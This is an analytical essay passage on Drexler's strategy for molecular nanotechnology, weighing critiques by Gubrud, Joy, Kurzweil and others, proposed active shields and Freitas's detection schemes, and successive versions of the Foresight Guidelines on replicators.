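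The strategy depends on how long the leading force's rivals stay behind and how long the defence takes to build. Drexler estimated neither, but he gave an example: if automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they would make a million years of ordinary progress in one year. Those systems were a second technology that did not exist, and without them the leading force might need its rivals to stay behind for decades.

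In an afterword he added in 1990, Drexler suggested another way to gain time: starting early. He thought serious public debate would begin only when serious development did. If development began while the supporting technology was still poor, it would go slowly and leave more time for debate. This would help if the date of the breakthrough depended mostly on progress in other fields. But an early start would also bring the breakthrough closer by training people, attracting money and alerting rivals. Drexler gave no reason to think the time gained would outweigh the time lost.

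### Keeping rivals behind without conquering them

Drexler wrote that the democracies could not win safety through conquest, and he wanted them to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. In the preceding chapter, however, he had written that nobody could predict the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers, and that the leading force would therefore probably make sure that "no opponents are allowed to catch up".

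Drexler wrote that the leading force would "likely" act this way, which could be read as a forecast he did not endorse, but he also used it to argue that the defence would work. If rivals can't catch up, the defence has to deal only with whatever attackers can gather in secret. Otherwise, it may have to withstand an enemy with the resources of half a continent, and he did not claim that it could.

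The leading force might leave foreign governments in place and deny them only assemblers. But it would then have to control their laboratories, and Drexler had already written that controlling a hostile power's laboratories amounts to conquest. The best reply is that he rejected conquest partly because invading nuclear-armed states would be so dangerous, and a power with the overwhelming advantage of assemblers might be able to disarm them without a war. This would not answer his other question, whether anyone could trust the conqueror to watch the world for ever.

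Trying to keep rivals behind also undermines the plan to reassure them. Drexler hoped that if the democracies were strong and left other governments alone, their opponents would see no advantage in attacking. But Soviet planners who had read his book would have seen that the winner expected to keep them behind permanently, which would have given them a reason to race, steal the technology or strike early. The democracies could have offered them cheap goods and a guarantee of their borders, but the guarantee would have been worth little because only the democracies would have had the power to break it.

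Drexler's answer was to build trustworthy institutions that were open to scrutiny, with checks and balances and aims so slow to change that even opponents might come to rely on them. He noted that democratic governments already had the power to blast continents, and that people lived with it because those governments were "fairly tame and stable". He thought they were more lazy and incompetent than evil. But powerful governments are tame partly because others can resist them, and the leading force would have no equals.

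It is also doubtful that a democracy would act as Drexler predicted. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Its arsenal was small at first, so its advantage was smaller than the one he imagined, but this is still the nearest precedent. If the leading force let a rival catch up with assemblers, the defence would face the arms race whose outcome he called hard to predict. If it stopped the rival, the democracies would be doing what he had said they must not do.

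### Gubrud's case against a race

Gubrud agreed with Drexler that assemblers would probably come and that armed rivals could not balance each other safely. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that states should avoid racing to build assemblers at all.

Gubrud relied on two ideas from the theory of nuclear deterrence. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain one by moving first. Nuclear weapons eventually reduced both kinds of instability, since each superpower could destroy the other whatever the other did. He thought assemblers would bring both back.

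Drexler supposed that manufacturing systems in an arms race could copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. Each missed generation would halve a country's relative strength, so a country that started an hour late would be behind by sixteen to one. The build-up might use up all the available materials and energy within a day. A government therefore could not safely wait to see whether its rival had begun.

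Gubrud imagined that in the crisis that followed, both sides would fill the oceans and the space around the Earth with small weapons. The advantage of striking first would grow with the number of weapons, because each would be closer to its nearest enemy and could hit it sooner. An attacker could order all its weapons to fire at the same moment, while the victim's warning could travel no faster than light.

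Gubrud also described how assemblers could weaken nuclear deterrence. A country could dig deep shelters for its whole population, build almost any number of interceptors and send insect-sized devices to disable an enemy's missiles in advance. A nuclear power that feared this might respond by building far more warheads. Gubrud could imagine molecular manufacturing producing millions of them.

Much of this depends on assumptions about weapons that nobody has built, and Gubrud accepted that early assemblers would be slower and need special facilities. More practically, he argued that even a huge national programme would gain a lead of only a few years, because research towards nanotechnology was already spread across universities and companies in many countries, and assemblers would cost more the earlier a country tried to build them. The leading country would then have to decide whether to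 impose a world order before the others caught up. He doubted that democratic politicians would attack a country that had not provoked them, especially one with a large nuclear arsenal.

If a one-hour lead gives a sixteen-to-one advantage, a lead of a few years would be more than enough to win. So Gubrud's doubts about a decisive lead are mainly about whether the leader would have the political nerve to use it, and partly about how slow the first machines would be. He granted that a country with a sufficient lead could plausibly disarm all its rivals. He thought no country would get that far ahead, but that the fear of a rival doing so would be the most compelling reason for everyone to race. If he was right, a government that publicly adopted Drexler's strategy would help cause the race it was trying to win.

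It was also never clear that the democracies would act together. Drexler wrote that together "we are the leading force". *Policy and Prospects*, another chapter of the 1991 book he co-wrote, imagines a race in which Japan leads, a hostile Europe is second and the United States trails. Strategists in all three democracies are shaken by what a technologically superior power could do. With the Soviet Union collapsing, allies had become the most likely competitors, and telling the democracies to keep the lead no longer settled which of them should have it.

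Instead of a race, Gubrud proposed that countries make agreements while relations were still good. He thought they could do a great deal to control assembler-made weapons if they had the will to do so and to cooperate, though he noted that a ban is easy to dismiss as impractical and unverifiable. The most threatening part of a build-up would be the sheer mass of weapons and the facilities to make them, and countries could let treaty partners monitor both on their territory. He wanted a treaty against weapons in space, a settlement of who owns resources in space and the oceans, and further nuclear disarmament. He envisaged an eventual "integrated international security system" under which nations would keep their own domestic laws and customs.

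By Gubrud's own figures, a country could go from peacetime production to a full arsenal within a day, so monitors who saw it break the treaty would have only hours to respond. They would also have to watch civilian factories, because those that made furniture could make missiles too. Gubrud admitted that a weak system would collapse in a serious crisis, and he did not explain how the treaty would stop a small group that needed only one destructive replicator. An agreement between states could deal with the arms race, but stopping such a group would also take something like Drexler's defence. The two men's positions were closer than they look, since both wanted a worldwide security system. Gubrud wanted rivals to agree on it before anyone had won the arms race, while Drexler offered them at most a part in a project led by the democracies.

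### Joy's case for relinquishment

The best-known call to give up the technology was *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a Wired essay by Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and enjoyed its promises, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and he reread the book. He now thought that some of Drexler's safeguards were naive and that assemblers were quite likely within twenty years. He also thought nanotechnology would be far easier to use destructively than constructively.

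Joy proposed relinquishment, which *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) described as the possible voluntary abandonment of research and technological progress in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Drexler's objection to personal restraint applies fully to this proposal, since the people who volunteer to stop will be the careful ones. Joy strengthened the objection by pointing out that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. A government can close its own laboratory more easily than it can persuade every company in the world to give up a market.

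Joy's account of the atomic bomb is the more valuable part of his essay, because it bears on whether a responsible group should get a weapon first. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began their work because they feared Hitler might get the bomb. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought they should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, because the first test was so close. Three months after the surrender, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, although Japan had not been the reason for starting the work.

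The physicists had also worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. The decision may have been reasonable, but a few people made it for everyone during a war.

A defender of Drexler could reply that the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, would surely have built one eventually even if the Americans had stopped. That is a fair point about proliferation, but it doesn't support the assumption that a responsible leader will stay responsible. The people in charge of the first assemblers would also have a nearly finished machine, a government that had paid for it and new reasons to use it.

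The inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was emerging from miniaturisation throughout industry, in countless projects with different aims, so there was no single project to stop. Abandoning it would deny treatment to the sick and ruin the economy of any country that tried. It would also drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred to give up only narrower kinds of technology, above all machines that can replicate in a natural environment.

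Kurzweil was right that the scope of a ban matters, and a narrow one avoids most of Drexler's complaint that nobody could define what to prohibit. Kurzweil's warning that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" is less convincing, because people working in secret lose access to large budgets, specialist suppliers and open scientific discussion. If assemblers take billions of dollars and many teams to build, a ban on the whole field would greatly slow anyone who defied it.

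He was reassured by the record of computer viruses, which he estimated had done less than a tenth of 1 per cent as much harm as computers had done good. He conceded that viruses don't usually kill, but said that people would respond far more intensely to something that did. They might, but computer users can tolerate thousands of small failures and learn from each one, and people couldn't learn that way how to defend against a replicator that eats the biosphere.

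Brown and Duguid (2001) made a different reply to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out*. They thought he had been too quick to believe that a technology was unstoppable, and they found the same mistake in earlier forecasts. In 1940 a physicist named Langer promised that uranium would heat and light people's homes and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power their cars. In 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. The forecasters had extended the technical trend but left out cost, protest, regulation and politics.

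Brown and Duguid's more recent example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Consumers, regulators and protesters then turned against it, without anyone negotiating a worldwide ban. One company had earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize turned up where it should not have been. Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a threat can do harm, because frightened societies come to see civil liberties as a luxury.

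Brown and Duguid's cases show that useful technologies can stall, which is a good answer to Drexler's argument that each step towards assemblers will follow because it is useful. But their cases are mostly consumer products, and consumer choice can't stop a secret weapons programme. Civil nuclear power fell far short of the forecasts while nuclear arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads. Public resistance can slow a commercial route to assemblers, but Drexler's worry about military rivals would remain.

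### Arguing by elimination

Drexler arrived at the idea of active shields, his name for the automated defence, by ruling out everything else. He wrote that no one had yet suggested a plausible alternative. This kind of argument works only if the list of alternatives is complete and the remaining option is better than the rejected ones.

Drexler's list of options left out some serious candidates. States could ban only free-range replicators. They could build the defence through an international project and allow no national ones. They could also agree to go slowly and inspect each other's large laboratories, accepting that the agreement might last thirty years rather than forever. Drexler did not treat the options as mutually exclusive, and his final strategy uses selective delay, international agreements and cooperation to support the democracies' lead. But if delay and agreements are useful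 parts of a plan, their failure as complete solutions is not enough reason to centre the plan on a race.

Drexler also judged the options he rejected more strictly than his own. He dismissed bans because they could not last indefinitely, but neither could his tactics of limited assemblers, sealed laboratories and secrecy. He would have answered that his delay gives people time to build the defence, whereas nobody builds it during a ban, so the world is as exposed when the ban fails as it was before. If the defence is possible, this does make each year of his delay worth more than a year of a ban. But a long ban would also give people time to develop the trustworthy institutions that he considered essential and that, he said, "do not evolve overnight".

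A worldwide ban with an 80 per cent chance of failing would still be better than a race with a 90 per cent chance of ending in war, tyranny or a defence that doesn't work. Drexler gave reasons for thinking that a ban would probably fail, but he said much less about the chance that a race would end badly. His strategy requires the democracies to win the race, stay ahead without provoking an attack, keep assemblers from thieves, finish the defence in time and then refrain from abusing it. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the plan would have about a one in three chance of succeeding.

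The claim that replicators are easier to design than defences is plausible, because an attacker needs only one design that works, while a defender has to stop them all. It is also the claim that most weakens Drexler's conclusion that the democracies should lead. If it is true, the world becomes dangerous when the first assembler appears, whoever builds it, so a responsible leader who hurries brings the danger forward. Hurrying makes sense only if somebody worse is close behind, and in 1986 Drexler could point to a general technological competition but to no rival close to an assembler. Eleven years later, Gubrud could still write that no country led the race because "there isn't any race and no one is even close".

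Drexler concluded from the lack of alternatives only that "it seems wise to consider" how people might build active shields. His argument supports studying them. It gives much weaker support to a race for the machines that the shields would require, because winning that race would start the period of danger whether or not the shields worked.

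## Active shields: the proposed defence and its critics

An active shield is an automated defence that finds dangerous devices and stops them, as white blood cells find and destroy germs. Drexler called it "active" to distinguish it from a wall, which only resists whatever hits it. His shield against replicators would consist of huge numbers of tiny machines, placed around the world before an attack began.

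A shield also differs from a weapon, at least in intention. People aim weapons and decide when to fire them, so an army that can defend its own country can usually invade another. Drexler wanted to make those decisions in advance by building machines that could act only against certain threats. He applied the term to any automated or semi-automated system whose purpose is to "protect without threatening". In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) quotes a similar definition from the Foresight Institute that includes built-in constraints to limit or prevent offensive use.

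An active shield differs from a police force, whose officers investigate people, use their own judgement and answer to a government. If the shield's machines could stop every dangerous replicator, nobody would need to watch all the people who might build one.

### From the laboratory to the world

Drexler warned that a shield would be harder to engineer than ordinary machinery such as a bridge, because it would have to withstand anything an intelligent enemy could design, not just weather and careless drivers. He therefore proposed to develop it through a small-scale arms race. Researchers in the sealed laboratories would build both attacking and defending replicators, test them against each other, and improve the defenders until they won reliably. They would then test larger systems in space before spreading the shield around the world.

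Researchers could test a shield more thoroughly than most military planners can rehearse a war, but only against attacks they had thought of, and not in the surroundings where it would have to work. A laboratory no wider than a hair could not reproduce a forest, and a habitat in space could hold only a small sample of the Earth's soils and species. The complete shield would get its first full test only when its builders released it into the biosphere.

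Drexler expected active shields to work, partly because immune systems already do something similar. He also thought the defenders would have the advantage of home ground, which they could prepare before any attacker arrived. He expected them to start out much stronger, because their builders could use replicators to make the hardware in enormous quantities, from designs far more advanced than an attacker's.

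### How far the immune system supports the idea

Immune systems show that cells can patrol a large and varied territory without central control, recognise invaders they have never met and usually destroy them. The human body makes defensive cells with an enormous variety of receptors, more or less at random, and kills most of those that react strongly to its own tissue. The remaining cells can recognise invaders without a list of known ones, as an active shield would also need to do.

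But this kind of recognition is slow. The body takes a week or more to build up its full response to a new germ. A replicator that copied itself every 1,000 seconds could double 600 times in a week, and on Freitas's figures 109 doublings would use up the biosphere's carbon if nothing slowed it down.

A species can also survive when its members' immune systems fail. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe, and the survivors' descendants eventually refilled the continent. But there is only one biosphere. Natural germs are also limited by their dependence on living hosts, since a germ that kills too many of them may die out too. That limit doesn't always protect the hosts. In recent decades, a fungus that people carried between continents has wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians. Someone designing a weapon could ignore the limit.

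A shield should be able to detect invaders more easily than an immune system can. The body has to tell one protein from another, but no living thing makes diamond gears, so a machine full of them should stand out. An attacker could use disguise, as the worms that cause schistosomiasis do when they cover themselves with molecules from their host's blood. The immune system analogy is good evidence that a shield could stop many attacks, but Drexler needed one that would stop practically all of them, for ever, which no immune system has done.

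### What the builders would need first

Drexler expected engineers to outdo evolution because a year's work by the automated engineering systems he envisioned would give them the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology. He did not think these systems would need humanlike minds. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people, and argued that designing a shield requires only technical AI.

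Even fast designers would have to wait for slow experiments. Molecular machines might fight a test battle in seconds, but to learn how the shield affected a forest over ten years, researchers would have to wait ten years or trust a simulation. They would also have to trust designs that no person could fully check. Even if the AI had no aims of its own, a mistake in a design would be in every copy of the machine. A separately developed AI could look for errors, and tests would catch many of them, but both would be least likely to catch rare faults that appear only when trillions of machines are at work.

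The shield's builders must also be the only ones with the million-year lead. A rival with the same engineering systems could spend the same year looking for ways to defeat the shield. Drexler avoided this problem by assuming that the leading force would already have kept its rivals from catching up.

A group would therefore need both trustworthy, enormously capable AI and military dominance over every other country before it could rely on a shield. By then it would already have won the race and dealt with its strongest enemies. The shield could protect the world from small groups and hidden projects afterwards, but it could not protect anyone during the race, the period Drexler's critics feared most.

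### A shield against missiles

Drexler also described a more conventional shield, when the United States was planning space-based defences against Soviet missiles. He pointed out that almost any system able to destroy missiles could also destroy the other side's defences or prevent their launch. Each side therefore had reason to fear the other's defences as well as its weapons.

Drexler's alternative was an automated system that would detect launches and fire only if they looked like a massive first strike. Its designers could make it unable to distinguish one side's missiles from the other's, and it would not be under "the day-to-day command of anyone's generals". The democracies could build it alone and let other countries inspect the key designs, components and production steps, or the two sides could build it together. Drexler left open whether either version would be practical before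 assemblers existed.

Most of the safety in this example comes from the high threshold. Nobody could use the system to blockade space, because it would let single rockets through. False alarms would also do little harm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. Drexler's system would not have fired in response to five missiles, and if it had wrongly detected a thousand, it would have fired into empty space.

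A shield against replicators can't ignore even a few of them, because a single replicator may be enough to start a disaster. It would have to act against individual devices among living things, so its errors could kill. Anyone who gained control of it could use the same precision against small targets.

The missile shield would also have favoured the Warsaw Pact, even though it treated both sides identically. In the 1980s NATO relied partly on the threat of nuclear escalation to deter the Warsaw Pact's larger armies in Europe. A system that stopped both sides' missiles would have weakened that threat without affecting those armies. An attacker might also avoid the shield by launching a few missiles at a time.

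### Freitas's plan for early detection

Freitas ended his paper on ecophagy with proposals that don't require a million-year lead or a dominant power. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators from non-biological hardware, though software simulations could continue. Satellites in geostationary orbit would watch the whole Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots. A long research programme would study attacks and countermeasures, work out how defensive machines could tell friend from foe, and eventually design the machines. If the technology advanced far enough, defenders would also sample land, sea and air directly.

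His paper covers several kinds of attack, and the methods are much better for some of them than for others:

| Threat | How defenders would find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators that eat living things | Infrared satellites | Slow replicators give off little heat |
| "Gray plankton", which multiply on the seabed before coming ashore | Temperature readings and samples from the seabed | Natural heat makes the readings hard to interpret |
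| "Gray dust", which floats in the air and blocks sunlight | Light sensors and dust monitors | Defenders may have only hours to respond |
| "Gray lichens", which build themselves mostly from rock | Samples of soil and rock | Defenders must sample all the world's land |
| Machines that multiply in secret and then kill | Monitors inside living cells | Attackers can hide outside cells |
| Ordinary weapons from nanofactories | No method proposed | The plan is about replicators |

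Some of Freitas's thresholds are uncertain, as the seabed case shows. He calculated that instruments could detect gray plankton once the replicators weighed 20,000 tonnes in total, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them in the oceans. They would then release about 0.005 watts of heat per square metre of seabed, but elsewhere in the paper he gives the Earth's natural heat flow as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much. He also assumed that heat would pass through the water by conduction, although moving water carries it away much faster. Sampling looks more promising, because at that mass about half of the cell-sized objects in the bottom millimetre of water would be replicators.

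### Nets, monitors and prepared defenders

Freitas proposed filtering gray dust out of the air with a net. Defensive machines would carry carbon fibres a nanometre thick and join them into a mesh with holes less than half a micrometre wide. About a million sites worldwide, roughly one for every town, would each launch 88 kilograms of machines. The net would cover the Earth and sink at ten centimetres a second, filtering the atmosphere in about twenty-four hours.

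That is slower than the attack, which would give defenders about fourteen hours' warning at best. Freitas expected the darkness to help the defenders, because machines that run on sunlight can't keep multiplying exponentially after they have blocked it. Within days, his net could then remove particles that would otherwise take about sixteen years to fall from a height of ten kilometres. He suggested that 10,000 times as much mesh could filter the air in about fifteen minutes, but by his figures that much mesh would weigh 44 million tonnes.

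The net would also catch spores, bacteria and ordinary dust. Insects and birds would need inspection, because they would have breathed in some of the replicators. By the time the replicators had blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight, each person's lungs could contain about 10,000 of them, so cleaning the sky would not be enough.

Freitas listed three advantages that a defender with equal technology would have against attackers that multiply quietly before they start killing. Defenders can prepare overwhelming numbers in advance. They can concentrate on fighting, while the attackers also have to copy themselves and hide. And disabling a complicated machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the attackers stop copying themselves and only destroy, preparation is the only advantage that remains fully effective, so he wanted defenders to find them before then.

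He also gave a condition under which defenders that don't copy themselves can stop a replicating population from growing:

M(defenders) ≥ (t / τ) × M(attackers)

Here M is total mass, t is the time a defender needs to find and disable one attacker, and τ is the attacker's copying time. If t is one second and τ is 100 seconds, the defenders need only 1 per cent of the attackers' mass. If finding each attacker takes an hour, they need 36 times the attackers' mass, so the advantage depends on finding the attackers quickly.

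Freitas's solution was to put monitors inside living things. About 100 billion of them, with a total volume of less than half a cubic centimetre, could inspect every cell in a human body once a day. About 10^21 monitors could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, spending 100 seconds on each cell. They would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use ten gigawatts, about 0.1 per cent of humanity's power use at the time.

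Fast copying makes attackers easier to find, so monitors could catch them early even if they inspected each cell only once a year. Suppose the number of attackers grows by a factor of e every 100 seconds, and each copy enters a different cell. The monitors should then meet one after roughly twenty minutes, when there are about 300,000 attackers with a combined weight of less than a billionth of a gram. Attackers could avoid this by multiplying in buildings, soil or bacteria, which the monitors don't cover, and entering monitored cells only when ready to kill.

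### The danger of autoimmunity

Bill Joy raised a more basic objection in his Wired essay. He saw no way to guarantee that a worldwide shield would never attack the biosphere, as the body's defences attack its own tissue in an autoimmune disease. He also thought such defences could not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

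False alarms would be a serious problem for an active shield. Freitas's monitors, for example, would carry out about 3 × 10^26 inspections a year. If they mistook a healthy cell for an attacker once in a trillion inspections, they would raise about ten million false alarms every second. A shield that killed every cell it flagged would slowly poison the world, even though each monitor was extremely accurate.

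Designers could reduce the danger by making the response to one alarm very mild. A monitor might call another of a different design to repeat the inspection. If the two designs made mistakes independently, and each erred once in a trillion inspections, only about 300 false alarms a year would get past both. But their mistakes might not be independent. Diatoms, a type of single-celled algae, build intricate glass shells, and both monitors could mistake an unstudied species for a machine. The shield would then keep attacking that harmless organism wherever it lived.

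Joy's objection does not prove that a shield must eventually destroy the biosphere. The builders could limit the damage from an error by leaving out equipment for digesting living matter, giving the machines little fuel and making them unable to copy themselves. But limits of this kind could also protect attackers. A defender that can't cut through tissue can't reach a machine inside it, and one that waits for several confirmations gives a fast replicator time to spread.

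### Defenders that copy themselves

A shield could do the most damage if its machines reproduced in the open, because it would then be a worldwide population of replicators. Drexler's plan does not require this. He wanted replicators to build the shield's hardware, which they could do inside factories. Freitas also preferred defensive machines that could not copy themselves. At the density he assumed, his 10^21 monitors would weigh only about 2,000 tonnes, so factories could make them without releasing any replicators.

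However, the stock of defenders can run out. An attacker that multiplied where the shield was thin could outnumber the local defenders before more arrived. Marlow therefore accepted the risk that Freitas wanted to avoid. He called active shields "seemingly suicidal", partly because he thought they would need an infallible artificial mind. Drexler's shield would need advanced AI to design it, but the finished machines might follow fairly simple rules, so this part of the criticism looks mistaken.

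Marlow's alternative was a "superswarm" of defensive replicators throughout the air, the oceans and the ground. Each machine would constantly transmit a signal that all was well. If the signals in an area weakened, the surrounding machines would attack and start copying themselves, so an enemy that destroyed machines or jammed their signals would trigger this response. The swarm would have no central command for an enemy to capture, and its healthy parts could attack faulty ones.

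However, a solar storm that interrupted the signals could look like an attack from everywhere at once and set off copying worldwide. Marlow hoped that false alarms would do little harm, because the machines would take apart only hostile devices and non-living material. He conceded that nobody could stop the swarm if it failed on a large scale. His proposal is therefore a poor answer to Joy, because a shared flaw in the swarm could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

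### Who would control the shield?

A system that can find and destroy forbidden machines anywhere can be used to enforce other rules too. Its controllers might start with replicators, then add a rival's missiles, and later the rival's factories or medical devices. Drexler acknowledged that the leading force would hold more concentrated power than any in history. To restrain it, he relied on both the shield's built-in limits and trustworthy institutions.

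Built-in limits conflict with the need to keep up with attackers. Because the shield's machines would be everywhere, attackers could capture some and study them for weaknesses. Someone would have to be able to alter the shield to fix those weaknesses, but whoever approved the changes could also remove the limits. Software companies have a similar problem, because the channel that delivers security updates can also deliver malicious code. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had entered several American government agencies through updates to a SolarWinds network-management program.

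Attackers would have difficulties too. They could not test a new weapon in the open without exposing it to the shield, and a failed test would give the defenders a sample to study. They might test it in private against captured shield machines, but the defenders could treat missing machines as a warning. The lead in design that Drexler envisaged would also help the defenders while it lasted. Attackers might therefore adapt more slowly than computer criminals do. But the shield's controllers would have to keep it effective, and resist the temptation to misuse it, for as long as the technology existed.

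Before deployment, foreign engineers could check that the first machines had no secret functions. They could also insist on examining every later change, but they would then need the power to refuse one, and a government facing an urgent threat might not wait for their permission.

### Shields that watch one another

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, tries to solve the problem of control by dividing the shield among many owners. It argues that as powerful technologies become cheap, a small group may be able to kill everyone. But it also argues that a world government strong enough to prevent this would attract people who wanted to abuse its power, and that the government's collapse could bring down civilisation.

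The proposed answer is a "multipolar" active shield, with different countries or organisations running different parts. Each part would watch the others as well as look for dangerous activity elsewhere. If one part broke the rules, the rest would combine to stop it. The chapter calls for the parts to be "mutually suspicious", so that the system would not depend on any one being incorruptible.

This shield would look much more like a police force than Drexler's did. It would have to monitor small laboratories, and perhaps private homes, to find people making dangerous molecules. The Foresight Institute hopes to protect privacy by encrypting the information and revealing it only when it meets criteria that everyone has agreed on in advance. The system would work like a sniffer dog, which reacts to explosives in a bag without revealing what else is inside. Some encryption methods already allow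 computers to search data without decrypting it, so the idea has some technical basis.

Such protection can easily disappear, as it did at the American National Security Agency. William Binney, an official there, developed a surveillance system called ThinThread that kept information about people encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections. It did so because the people in charge preferred a system that restrained them less, not because of any technical obstacle.

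The shield's misuse of information would also be harder to detect than its misuse of force. If one part of the shield attacked a city, the other parts could detect it, but they might miss a secret transfer of private data, because a system that hides what it observes also makes its leaks hard to detect. The shield's decisions would also depend on sensors, and someone who tampered with enough of them could make an innocent laboratory look guilty, or the reverse.

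The chapter compares the shield to Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) whose many participants check one another. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because a large enough majority of participants can still change the outcome. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in a program on Ethereum and took tens of millions of dollars' worth of its currency. Most of the participants then agreed, for good reasons, to change the ledger and return the money. Those who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. A country that objected to a change in a worldwide shield could not opt out in the same way, because the machines would still be all around it.

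Mutual checking works best when the parts are independent. If every owner used the same open design, as the chapter recommends, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere. Different designs would reduce this danger but make it harder for owners to understand one another's machines, and they might mistake a harmless difference for a betrayal. The parts would also have to remain roughly equal in strength, because the other countries' suspicion would no longer restrain a country whose share could defeat all of theirs.

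Multipolar shields improve on Drexler's answer to abuse if a balanced system is already running. An official who wanted to misuse one part would face opponents able to resist, whereas Drexler's leading force would face no such opponents. But the proposal relies on the kind of balance Drexler thought fast replicators would destroy, and it doesn't explain how to keep that balance when one side makes a sudden advance.

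It also leaves open how the world would reach that arrangement. The owners would have to switch on their parts together, and the Foresight Institute acknowledges that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power. Either country might fear that the other would deploy first, and detailed designs prepared in advance would make a sudden deployment easier. The chapter admits that it has "no simple answer" to this incentive to strike first, and that an active shield might itself be "a permanent military takeover". It recommends trade, defence pacts and contact between scientists, which might make a government more willing to wait for its rivals but would not let those rivals verify that it was waiting.

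## The Foresight Guidelines and other rules written in advance

Nobody could build active shields in the 1990s, because the shields needed the same technology they would defend against, but rules for researchers could be drafted without it. On 19 February 1999, twelve people, including Drexler and Ralph Merkle, met in Monterey, California, for a three-day workshop on how to develop molecular nanotechnology safely. The Foresight Institute and a sister foundation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, sponsored it. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the foundation, was the main author of the resulting rules, the Foresight Guidelines.

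The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's essay appeared in Wired in April 2000. They invited Joy to a session in May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The version they published a month later instead included a possible insurance discount for developers who followed the rules.

The Guidelines were consistent with Drexler's strategy, since they set rules for the side he wanted to win. In the Foresight Institute's press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle says that open development in democratic countries is the safest approach, and that vigorous research is essential "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

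### Three versions

The first public version of the guidelines, 3.7, has one firm rule about copying: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The Foresight Institute only "discouraged" evolution. In the design rules, it also suggested built-in safeguards, such as expiry dates and a dependence on artificial substances.

Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines in 2004, after Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories don't need free-roaming replicators. In version 4, the Foresight Institute asked manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines except in "approved and controlled circumstances", and then only if the machines were incapable of evolving. This version no longer had expiry dates, and its rules were arranged as three scorecards, on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance with each item from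 0 to 5.

The scorecards were a poor way to handle a catastrophic risk. A company could score zero on the rule against replication in nature and still get 35 out of 40 with full marks on the other seven items. The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, also complained that nobody had explained what to do with a score, and that the drafters wanted rules that were both specific and minimal, although rules usually get longer as they get more specific. The drafters could answer that they expected detailed, enforceable rules to come later, once there was something specific to regulate.

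Jacobstein (2006) set out version 6 in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*. He narrowed the target from all self-replicating machines to "autonomous replicators" and accepted that other replicating systems might have uses in medicine, environmental monitoring and security.

| | Version 3.7 (2000) | Version 4 (2004) | Version 6 (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators | Must be unable to copy themselves in nature | Manufacturers should use none, with approved exceptions | Manufacturers need no autonomous ones; others may be acceptable with controls |
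| Evolution | Discouraged | Machines must be incapable of it | Designs that permit it are inherently unsafe |
| Treaties | No endorsement | No endorsement, but treaties might cover particular weapons | The same, with more hope for verification |
| Rogue replicators | Rules should not restrict defences | Governments should sponsor research on defences | Society may need an "immune system" in place beforehand |

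The change of name in version 6 fixed an inconsistency in version 4, which defined a self-replicating machine as one that contained both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. One suggested safeguard was to make such machines depend on instructions from outside, but they would then no longer meet the definition.

Jacobstein kept the same definition for autonomous replicators, and it fits nanofactories badly. A nanofactory that could make all its own parts from purified feedstock would arguably count as an autonomous replicator if its memory held its own design, but not if that design were deleted. It would be unable to survive in the wild with or without the design.

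### How the rules would stop a leak

Suppose a company wants to clean a polluted river with microscopic machines that break down one industrial chemical. The cheapest method would be to release a few and let them multiply in the water, but the first rule forbids this. The company therefore lets the machines multiply in a tank instead and uses them to make a simpler product, which can clean the river but can't copy itself. The remaining danger is that some of the copying machines wash out of the tank.

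Merkle used the name "broadcast architecture" for a design in which those machines carry no complete plan of themselves. A transmitter beside the tank sends the building instructions, and each machine follows them as they arrive. A machine that escapes gets no signal and stops building. The operator can halt all the machines by switching off the transmitter. Kurzweil wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that the Guidelines included a ban on replicators that contain their own codes. He considered this a sensible, limited form of relinquishment.

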